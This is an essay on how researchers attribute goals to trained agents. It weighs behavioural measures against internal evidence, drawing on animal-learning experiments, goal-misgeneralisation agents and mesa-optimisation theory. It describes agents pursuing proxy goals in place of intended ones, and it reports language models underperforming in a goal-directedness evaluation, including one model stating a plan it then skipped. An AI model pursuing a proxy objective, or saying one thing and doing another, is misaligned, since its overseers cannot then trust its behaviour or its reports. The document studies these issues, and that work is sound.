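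and the odds fall to about 13.5 to 1 after one penalty and 1.2 to 1 after two, but then level off at about 1 to 1 however many more arrive. If one such episode in a hundred is bad, they level off at about 10 to 1. An agent that blames itself can reasonably go on trusting its partner.

The agent may attribute its penalties to its own slips in following the partner. This fits its training, in which such slips probably caused most of the penalties it received beside an expert. If so, the agent should follow more closely after each penalty. Recording its distance from the partner before and after penalties would help test this.

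### The price of an incorrigible belief

A simpler way to defend the false-belief reading is to suppose that the agent can't treat penalties as evidence about its partner at all. This is plausible because nothing in its training made that inference useful, but it has drawbacks.

One problem with attributing a false belief is that the supposed belief no longer does much of what beliefs do. The agent's memory of the route responds to evidence, because it changes when the partner demonstrates a different route. But the network need not have any state that corresponds to "my partner is reliable". It may simply be built to copy routes, and then saying that it believes its partner is reliable adds nothing to saying that it copies routes.

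The same supposition could make any other goal consistent with the agent's behavior. For example, the agent might want to reach the highest point on the map and believe, whatever the evidence, that its partner is about to lead it there. That is absurd, but the penalties are no evidence against it, and it explains why the agent follows its partner just as well as the belief that the partner knows the order does. If the intended goal is a better candidate, there must be another reason, such as that training rewarded correct visits.

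The original DeepMind episode in which the bot led correctly at first and then went wrong is also hard to explain as a false belief. An agent that wanted correct visits and had stored the correct route should have kept to that route instead of following the bot. A defender of the false-belief reading could add that the agent always believes the latest demonstration is correct. A plot of a single episode can't rule that out, but it would be a second belief that the agent holds whatever the evidence.

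### Any goal fits any behaviour

An observer can adjust the beliefs they attribute to an agent in order to keep attributing the same goal to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out the general form of this freedom in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which addresses the problem of inferring human preferences from behaviour. They treat an agent as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the agent wants and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

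Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives. We therefore can't infer what an agent wants from its behavior unless we already know something about how it plans.

A cut-down version of the sphere game illustrates this. There are two situations, one with a good guide and one with a bad guide, and in each the agent can either follow the guide or go to the other sphere. In the good guide's company, following leads to the correct sphere. In the bad guide's company, the other sphere is correct. The agent follows in both situations. Let R_order be +1 for going to the correct sphere and −1 for going to the wrong one, and let R_follow be +1 for following and −1 for not following. At least four pairs then produce the same behaviour:

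| Reward function | Planner | Description of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R_order | Chooses the best action as if every guide were good | It wants correct visits and has a false belief |
| R_follow | Chooses the best action | It wants to follow |
| 0 for everything | Follows whatever the reward function is | It follows from habit |
| −R_follow | Chooses the worst action | It hates following and always acts against its wishes |

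Watching the agent in more environments would not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't help much either. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. A short extra step computes the policy from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short operations also turn any policy into pairs like the last three in the table, which are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. These results assume a programming language in which the operations are short to write.

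The further claim that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than these degenerate ones is a conjecture based on the intricacy of human biases. It doesn't obviously apply to the follower, since the planner with the false belief in the table is also very simple. But simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer that planner.

The table also shows a weakness in the proxy-goal reading. One of the degenerate constructions is a reward function that gives a point for whatever the policy already does, and in this small game R_follow differs from such a function only in scale. Saying that the agent "wants to follow" then only restates that it follows. For the claim to add anything, the goal has to be a state of affairs, such as being near the partner, that the agent would take different actions to reach in different circumstances.

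People routinely agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share "normative assumptions" about which goals an agent is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Line 1 of the argument from persistence is such an assumption, and it does not come from observation alone. It excludes the planner that treats every guide as good, so anyone who uses it to interpret the follower has already decided that the follower doesn't plan that way.

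They suggest that looking inside an agent could help, and give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting as if he had them. She stays in. Perhaps she wants the money, and her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it exceeds one half. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and her algorithm estimates the chance from his confidence and stays in if it is below one half. Reading the algorithm would show which explanation is right, but only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and a neural network's variables have no names.

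### When an animal's behaviour counts as a habit

Experimenters who study animal learning can't read the algorithm either, so their best-known procedures change either how much the animal values an outcome or how much the outcome depends on the animal's action. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that a single episode can't be interpreted, and that attributing a thought to an animal requires studying how it responds to a whole class of sensory inputs.

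In the outcome devaluation test, the experimenter makes an outcome less attractive and watches whether the animal still works for it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) let rats press a lever for one kind of food while a second kind arrived regardless of what they did. They then paired one of the foods with illness so that the rats came to dislike it, and tested whether the rats would still press the lever. Rats pressed less if the food they now disliked was the one they had worked for. Since no food came during the test, the rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Adams later found that after much longer training, rats may keep pressing for a food they no longer want. According to Bowers and Timberlake (2018), Polack and colleagues have shown that responding also follows changes in the value of an unpleasant outcome. Such an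 outcome is closer to the penalties in the sphere game.

In a contingency test, the food keeps its value but no longer depends on the action. For example, the experimenter might deliver the food just as often when the rat doesn't press the lever. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats then press less. Here, a response that persists in both tests counts as a habit.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a demanding version of this standard. They argue that an animal's action deserves an explanation in terms of belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from the rational interaction of a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. They accept that a negative result can mislead. Making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard it works for sugar solution only if it has previously had the solution and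 food pellets while thirsty. If the rat lacks that experience, a careless experimenter would take its unchanged behaviour to show that it has no relevant desire.

*Automaintenance in guinea pigs* (Poling and Poling, 1978) combines the two tests. Hungry guinea pigs received a piece of food shortly after a lever appeared, and they regularly touched the lever although they didn't need to. They seldom touched it when the same food was freely available in the cage, but they continued when only a different food was. They also touched it much less when doing so cancelled the food. So an unnecessary response can still depend on what the food is worth to the animal and on whether the response cancels it.

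### Pigeons that peck their food away

Pigeons seem to do worse in a similar arrangement. If a small disc, called a key, lights up for a few seconds before grain arrives, pigeons start to peck the key even though the grain would come anyway. David and Harriet Williams (1969) changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. A pigeon could get all the grain by not pecking, but most of their 13 birds kept pecking and lost much of it.

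The pigeons might have pecked because they had come to like the light going off, which on trials without a peck happened just as the grain arrived. Schwartz, in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), tested this with four pigeons. The light came on for six seconds and then stayed on while the grain was available, so it now went off when the food ended. For two of the birds, a peck also had no effect on how long the light stayed on. Those two pecked on 65 and 66 per cent of trials, and the others on 47 and 50 per cent. Even 47 per cent was higher than the figures for 10 of the 13 birds in the original experiment.

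The pigeons were sensitive to losing grain when they pecked, though not enough to stop. Schwartz and Williams showed this in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* by comparing trials with a red key, on which pecks cancelled the grain, and trials with a white key, on which the grain didn't depend on pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) then found that whether pecks earned food affected the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones, which they propose come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern. An observer who only counted pecks would have missed this difference, and "following the partner" could also be a mixture of different kinds of behaviour.

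The pigeons might peck because they falsely believe that pecking brings food. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that, in such cases, an animal that gets food some of the time might keep believing that its response causes it. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of one pigeon over 40 trials, which contains two full cycles of the same pattern. When the bird pecked, the food stopped, so the light no longer predicted food and the pecking died away. Once the bird had stopped pecking, food followed the light again and the pecking returned. If a belief that pecking produces food were responsible, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but here it restored the pecking.

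Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, reproduce this behaviour with a reinforcement-learning model that has two parts. One learns the consequences of actions and can work out that pecking costs food. The other attaches a value to features of the scene, such as the light, and favours actions directed at valuable ones. The model scores a peck by a weighted sum,

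(1 − ω) · A + ω · V,

where A is how much better or worse the peck is than the best action according to its consequences, V is the value of the light, and ω is the weight of the second part. Holding back gets no bonus from V. To take invented numbers, if A is −1 and V is 0.5, the model favours pecking over holding back whenever ω is more than two thirds, although one part of it has learned that pecking is a mistake.

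Varying ω produces both birds that keep pecking and birds that learn to refrain. This could explain why a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, with a slightly different procedure, found much less persistent pecking than the original. But Lesaint and colleagues tuned their parameters by hand and aimed only to reproduce the general pattern, so the model doesn't establish that this explanation is correct. It does show that a false belief, a wrong goal and a habit need not be mutually exclusive descriptions of a whole agent, because one part of a system may detect that its behaviour is failing while another part keeps the behaviour going.

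### Chicks that chase a retreating cup

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) placed each of 40 hungry four-day-old chicks in a narrow runway with a cup from which it had learned to eat. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20, it moved half as far. In each group, the whole visible surroundings moved with the cup for ten chicks, and only the cup moved for the other ten.

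Suppose the cup starts at a distance d and the chick takes x steps towards it. If the cup moves half as far as the chick, the new distance is d − x/2, so the chick has to walk twice the usual distance to reach it. If the cup moves twice as far, the new distance is d + x, and the chick has to turn round. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. With the cup moving half as far, chicks reached it on 94 per cent of trials when the surroundings moved too and 99 per cent when only the cup moved. With the cup moving twice as far, the figures were 22 and 35 per cent. When Hershberger switched off the device at the end, all four groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials.

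The chicks were hungry and ate when they reached the food, so it would be strange to conclude that they didn't want it, or that they wanted to chase cups. Yet they kept using a means that visibly failed, so they are a counterexample to line 1 of the argument from persistence if "wants" has its everyday sense. Hershberger concludes that a chick selects what to approach and that its movements then follow automatically, so the intention is real but the chick can't choose another way to carry it out. Heyes and Dickinson would not speak of intention until the approach itself is shown to be sensitive to its results. Allen and Bekoff cited these chicks when they suggested that a success rate of about 30 per cent might sustain a false belief. The cycling pigeon counts against their suggestion only by analogy, because it was pecking at a light, not running after a cup.

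The chicks for which only the cup moved did improve at first, by heading for a strip of glittering tape that marked the spot where they and the cup would meet. Then they began to turn towards the cup too soon, and drove it away again. One chick in the harder condition eventually did well, succeeding on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was in front of it. But it had only found a way round its response to the cup, and when it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others.

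### Tests for a trained agent

Natural selection can make an animal's responses look rational in the conditions that shaped them, even if the animal does no reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson therefore hold that only situations that depart from those conditions can show whether behaviour is intentional. Training can likewise make following an expert look like a sensible way to earn points, whatever is going on inside the agent. Pairing the agent with an anti-expert provides the needed departure from its training conditions.

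It is also close to a contingency test, since following now loses points instead of earning them. The agent failed this test, but its situation differs from the pigeons'. Whenever the pigeons held back, food still followed the light, which renewed their tendency to peck. The follower's weights are frozen, so its tendency to follow doesn't need renewing and, unlike a rat's, can't gradually fade. The result shows that the agent's following didn't respond to the changed contingency within an episode, but the cause could be a habit, a final desire to follow or an incorrigible belief. Even if it is a habit, we may not learn much about the mechanism from that. Butterfill observes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that the category of mere response behaviour includes reflexes, learned reactions to stimuli and some instrumental actions, and that a single model may not cover them all.

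An experimenter could first change the penalties that the existing network receives, giving it a reward input of +1 or 0 instead of −1 while the agent follows the anti-expert. If the agent moves in exactly the same way, the penalties did not affect its behaviour, and the idea that it blames itself and follows more closely in response is wrong. If it follows less closely without the penalties, that idea gains support.

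An experimenter could test for a false belief by having an expert demonstrate the route and then disappear. After the agent has run the route alone and earned points for it, the experimenter would introduce an anti-expert. An agent that wants correct visits has good reason to stay on a route that is working. If it leaves to follow the anti-expert, the false-belief explanation requires that it trusts any visible partner over its own successful experience. A final desire to follow and a habit of following both predict that it will leave.

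A further test could separate a wrong goal from a habit. The experimenter blocks the usual path, or has the partner back away whenever the agent approaches directly and wait whenever it takes a roundabout way. An agent that wants to be near its partner should find the roundabout way, while one with a habit should keep pressing forward, as the chicks did. An agent that trusted its partner to show the order would also have reason to find the roundabout way, so the experimenter would also need the test for a false belief to tell whether the agent values following for its own sake.

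A devaluation test would take more preparation, because MEDAL-ADR has no counterpart of hunger that an experimenter could satisfy. Experimenters would have to train another agent in a game where correct visits earn points in some episodes and nothing in others. The colour of the sky could show which kind of episode it is, and the agent would need something else worth doing when visits earn nothing. Given the result with the thirsty rats, the experimenters should teach the agent what the colour means in episodes without a partner, and check that it has learned this. They would then bring the partner back under the colour that means visits earn nothing, holding the reward input at zero so that the agent can't learn during the test. If the agent had been following the partner for the points, it should turn to the other task. If it keeps following, its behaviour doesn't depend on the current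 value of correct visits.

Each of these tests needs a control for ability. Before treating a failure to get round an obstacle as a sign of habit, the experimenter should check that the agent can get round it to reach something other than its partner. The agent may never have learned to move away from a target in order to reach it, in which case it would fail whether or not its goal was to follow its partner.

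## Goals read off behaviour and goals found inside the network

People who agree about everything an agent does may still disagree about its goal, because they disagree about what a goal is. On the behavioural view, an agent has whatever goal best predicts what it does. On the inner-state view, a goal is a state inside the agent that drives its actions, and behaviour is only evidence of it. People who hold different views can therefore assign different goals to the agent that follows the anti-expert.

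### Treating a system as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). One can reason from its physical make-up, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its position would have. Dennett called the third strategy the intentional stance. It is the practical choice for a person playing against a chess program, who can't trace the machine's circuits and may know nothing about its code. The player can still predict that the program will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

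Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them. On his view, it would be a mistake to ask whether the chess program truly wants to win, beyond playing as if it does.

In the sphere game, the stance seems to support the view that the agent's goal is to follow its partner. An observer who assumes this goal can predict the agent's path behind both an expert and an anti-expert, but one who assumes that it wants to visit the spheres in order will mispredict its path behind the anti-expert, unless they also assume that it has a false belief about the partner. Because the observer attributes beliefs and desires together, they can always keep a goal by adjusting the beliefs. Choosing between combinations of beliefs and desires therefore requires some way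 of comparing how well they predict behaviour.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. They represent a goal as a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. They measure how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it pursues U than by guessing at random.

A utility function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, the measure therefore uses the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

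π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

The number β sets how consistently the policy picks the better options. At 0 it chooses at random, at high values it nearly always chooses the best option, and at negative values it favours the worse ones. The agent's score, its maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes from the β that fits it best:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

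Here π is the agent's actual policy, the sum runs over its decisions, and |D| is the number of options at each one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the highest score possible with two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

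A simplified sphere game with invented numbers shows how the measure compares two goals. The agent stands on a grid where four corridors meet, with a sphere at the end of each. One sphere is the correct next one, and the partner walks down one of the corridors. For simplicity, the agent can see which sphere is correct and where the partner goes. It follows the partner with probability 0.91 and takes each of the other three corridors with probability 0.03. Let U_follow be 1 if the agent goes where the partner goes, and let U_order be 1 if it goes to the correct sphere. Each is 0 otherwise.

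For U_follow, the best-fitting model also follows with probability 0.91, so the score is

0.91 · ln 0.91 + 0.09 · ln 0.03 + ln 4 ≈ 0.98.

If the partner always goes to a wrong sphere, the best-fitting model for U_order goes to the correct one with probability 0.03 and divides the rest equally among the other three:

0.03 · ln 0.03 + 0.97 · ln(0.97/3) + ln 4 ≈ 0.19.

| Partner's choice of sphere | Score for "follow the partner" | Score for "visit in the right order" |
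|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Always wrong | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Right half the time | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The two goals get identical scores when the partner is reliable, which reflects the ambiguity in the agent's training, and different scores when the partner is a bad guide. The agent gets a positive score for visiting the spheres in the right order, even though it almost never does so, because the score depends on predictability, and consistent failure is as predictable as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can give worse-than-random performance a negative sign, which would change the 0.19 to −0.19. If there were only two corridors, following a bad guide would be the same behaviour as avoiding the right sphere, so the unsigned scores would tie.

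The real game is harder to score because the agent can't see the correct order. An agent that pursued that order would have to work it out from its penalties, so predicting what it would do requires an assumption about how well it can reason.

### Separating willingness from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this problem by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

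GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random]).

R_π is the agent's return on the task, R_random is the return from acting at random, and R_best is the return an agent with the same relevant capabilities would get by using them fully. A weak agent that uses its capabilities fully scores 1, which is more than a strong agent scores if it uses only some of its own.

Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of up to five. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10 per cent. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in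 a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should probably measure each block several times, but then proceeded after measuring each one once.

The team tested eight models in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short by so little that the gap could be due to chance. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of.

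Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness, but they also note that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal very effectively. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean either that the agent has little drive or that it is driven towards something else.

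The formula's numerator is negative for the follower, because the agent does worse behind an anti-expert than a random policy would. The denominator depends on what the agent can learn from its penalties, which nobody has measured. If it can't learn from them, the best it could do is take the point for the first sphere and stop, which is hardly better than acting at random. The denominator would then be close to zero, and the ratio would mean very little. If it could work out the order, it would be giving up a large reward, and the ratio would be clearly negative. So it would be premature to call the follower unwilling to visit the spheres in order without separately testing what it can learn from its penalties.

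### Objections to measuring goals from outside

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) returns to the mouse in a series of awkward cases. In one, there is no cheese, so no strategy for getting it beats any other, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so the mouse's behaviour couldn't reveal whether it wanted to reach the hole.

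The measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives 0 for any goal that the agent's decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and the point applies to people too. Someone stranded on an island can long for rain without doing anything that brings it closer. A defender of the behavioural view has to say that she would act differently if she could influence the weather, which appeals to situations that may never arise.

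Their objection about granularity causes more trouble. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or whatever will relieve its hunger. If a list of conditions describes a goal, adding a condition gives a slightly more specific goal, and replacing a condition with a similar one, or one that it implies, gives a nearly equivalent goal. If the goal is to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would count. The follower's goal might likewise be to stay near its partner, to stay near anything that moves like its partner, or to enter each sphere that its partner has just entered.

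One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They computed the best policies for reaching a goal region on a small grid, then enlarged the region. As it grew, the policies scored lower for the reward that defined them, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted them better. The measure can therefore favour a more specific goal than the one used to construct the policy.

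Its results also depend on which outcomes the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the observer counts actions as outcomes, any agent without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. A score may also be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something the observer didn't include.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the model covers only a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This objection matters less in the sphere game, because the partner is a script and can be treated as part of the environment.

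They conclude that goal-directedness is not objectively measurable. In their view, a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. They don't object to using such scores as a practical tool if researchers state the assumptions and use the scores only in appropriate settings.

### A reply from the behavioural view

A defender can accept that a score depends on the framework and deny that this makes it subjective. An object's speed depends on the frame of reference, but people who agree on a frame can measure the speed and be wrong about it. Similarly, once an observer has specified the outcomes and the range of situations, the follower's scores for two goals are facts that anyone can check. In the four-corridor game, given those outcomes and situations, "follow the partner" predicts the agent better than "visit in the right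 order" when the partner is wrong. MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a goal is absent.

How finely to specify a goal is partly a practical problem. If two candidate goals would lead to different behaviour in some situation, an experimenter can set up that situation, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese. If they would never lead to different behaviour, a behaviourist can say that there is no fact about which of them the agent has. People's goals are often indefinite in the same way. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cheese may have no settled attitude to buffalo mozzarella until she finds no other cheese there.

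Dennett offered a further defence in *Real Patterns* (1991), arguing that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. A goal that summarises thousands of movements briefly and predicts most of them captures something about the agent, even if another goal does almost as well.

This is a good defence of comparative claims, such as the claim that a goal of following predicts the agent's behaviour better than a goal of making correct visits in a given set of situations. It does not justify speaking of *the* goal, and the results still depend heavily on which situations are chosen. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a small early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. An engineer who wants to know what the follower will do with a new kind of partner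 needs a prediction for untested situations. The same researchers suggest that reverse-engineering the network might eventually provide one, because knowledge of how it works could carry over to new conditions.

### An objective that the network uses

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of a goal as an inner state. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces might sometimes run a search of its own, in which case the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective.

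A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. One could say its objective is to behave like a bottle cap, but that tells us nothing new. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which only an optimiser has, from the behavioural objective, which is whatever a perfect method of inferring objectives from behaviour would recover. Arguably, every system has a behavioural objective.

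To illustrate how the wrong mesa-objective could arise, they describe an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training can't distinguish the objective "reach a door" from "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, a mesa-optimiser with the second objective would skilfully navigate to the red objects. This is the strongest form of the proxy-goal description of the follower, in which the network carries out a search with the proxy as its objective.

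But a network that had only learned to turn towards red things would also end up at the red objects, without having a mesa-objective. By this standard, the follower has a goal only if it searches through possible actions or plans, and getting round obstacles doesn't show that it does. The standard may be too strict, since Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

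Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann use a broader notion in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Roughly, a policy has an internally represented goal if the network selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. The network doesn't need a separate search procedure or an explicit formula for its objective. The follower would have a goal of this kind if it chose its movements by predicting which would keep it near its partner. DeepMind's auxiliary loss trained the network to represent where the partner is, but that isn't enough for it to have this goal, since someone trying to avoid a wasp also keeps track of where the wasp is.

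### A cheese signal that researchers can edit

The maze-running mouse from the early experiments on goal misgeneralisation gives a rare look at what such an inner state might be. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network that controls the mouse in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

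Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, so cheese that is nearby but many steps away still attracts the agent. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A single preference that weighs the nearness of the cheese against the pull of the corner might produce the same pattern, so the behaviour again does not settle which description is right.

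The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values. They inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' values with those the network had produced in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

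The researchers could also steer the agent towards a location they chose. When they set one value out of 32,768 to a high number, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. They had more trouble steering it to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-related signals that they didn't find.

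These results are stronger than a correlation between a channel and the cheese, because changing the signal changes what the agent does. They show that the network has an internal signal for the location of something the agent approaches, and that this signal helps steer the agent. But the signal may not be a goal, because an edit could work by making the network represent cheese where there is none. That would change where the agent goes without changing its goal.

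Two further findings suggest that the signal is the network's record of where the cheese is rather than its attraction to cheese, though neither is decisive. First, the agent sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Second, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect, though one might expect a stronger desire for cheese to change the agent's behaviour. An edit that made the agent avoid the cheese while leaving this record intact would be better evidence of a changed goal.

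Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals inside networks, since different networks may pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This counts against a universal goal detector, but not against Mini and colleagues' method, which traces a signal through one network and checks it by intervening.

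Their other argument is harder to answer. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it only registers something yellow, so its goal may depend partly on its surroundings. The 11 channels respond to the cheese, but they might represent cheese, the patch of colour that depicts it, or the place where the mouse can find a reward. Moving the signal around doesn't show which of these the channels represent.

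### Preferences among objects the agent has never met

Brown and Young studied only behaviour, and their maze agents show how much it can reveal when an experimenter varies the situation systematically. Twelve of their 108 agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 went on to a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. The 276 test pairs included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

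If V_A is an agent's preference score for object A, the probability that it chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))).

This replaces 276 separate choice frequencies with 24 numbers. It also imposes consistency, because an agent that usually prefers A to B and B to C must usually prefer A to C. The scores were 89.73 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

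Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond mainly chose red objects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent acquired only a weak preference for the new feature.

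Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, all features start at 0, and they gain value equally fast. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red and cross also rise to 0.5, but blue and diamond don't change, so the old preferences persist. If the next goal is a red diamond, it starts at 0.5 because diamond already has that value. Training then adds only 0.25 to each of its features, leaving diamond at 0.75 and red at 0.25.

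The full model lets features gain value at different speeds and affect one another. With 57 parameters fitted to all 298 agents, it correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of cases, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the latest goal was right in 77.28 per cent. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well as the full model, so what an agent has trained on seems to matter much more than the order. All the agents had the same network design and training algorithm, and each sequence of goals had only one training run.

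These results partly support the behavioural view, because the agents chose among new objects consistently enough for a set of preferences to predict their choices. Without that consistency, there would have been little point in attributing goals to them. But the results support attributing a set of attractions to various features, which differs from a goal like "reach red crosses". The agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, though agents trained on more varied features pursued more of them.

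Coherent preferences are much weaker evidence of a goal in the inner-state sense than in the behavioural sense. A steel ball halfway between two magnets will roll to the stronger one. Its "choices" among any number of magnets will be consistent, because the strength of each magnet's pull is a single number. A network that steers towards whichever object most activates its shape and colour detectors would be consistent for the same reason. Coherence shows that one ranking can summarise an agent's choices, but not whether the agent predicts or evaluates any outcome.

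If following is like the early preference for blue diamonds, later training meant to repair the follower by rewarding something else might leave the tendency largely in place, and it could reappear with a new kind of partner. To prevent this, the new training would have to include cases where following loses points. Nobody has tested whether preferences for objects and a tendency to follow partners persist in the same way.

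### Where the two views part over the follower

On the behavioural view, the follower's goal in the situations that researchers have tested is to go where its partner goes or has led it. That goal predicts the follower's path with the fewest extra assumptions, whether the partner is an expert or an anti-expert. The follower could instead have the intended goal and a false belief about its partner, but this requires an extra assumption that explains nothing else. There may be no fact about whether the goal is to follow the partner or to repeat the partner's route, except where tests have separated the two.

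On the inner-state view, the anti-expert experiment doesn't settle what the agent's goal is, because it recorded the agent's path and score but not what produced them. If the network predicts which movements will keep the agent close to its partner and chooses them for that reason, the agent's goal is the proxy. If the agent is trying to reach the next correct sphere and uses the partner to identify it, the agent has the intended goal but bad information. If the partner's position feeds directly into steering, the agent has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' standard, and probably none by the broader one.

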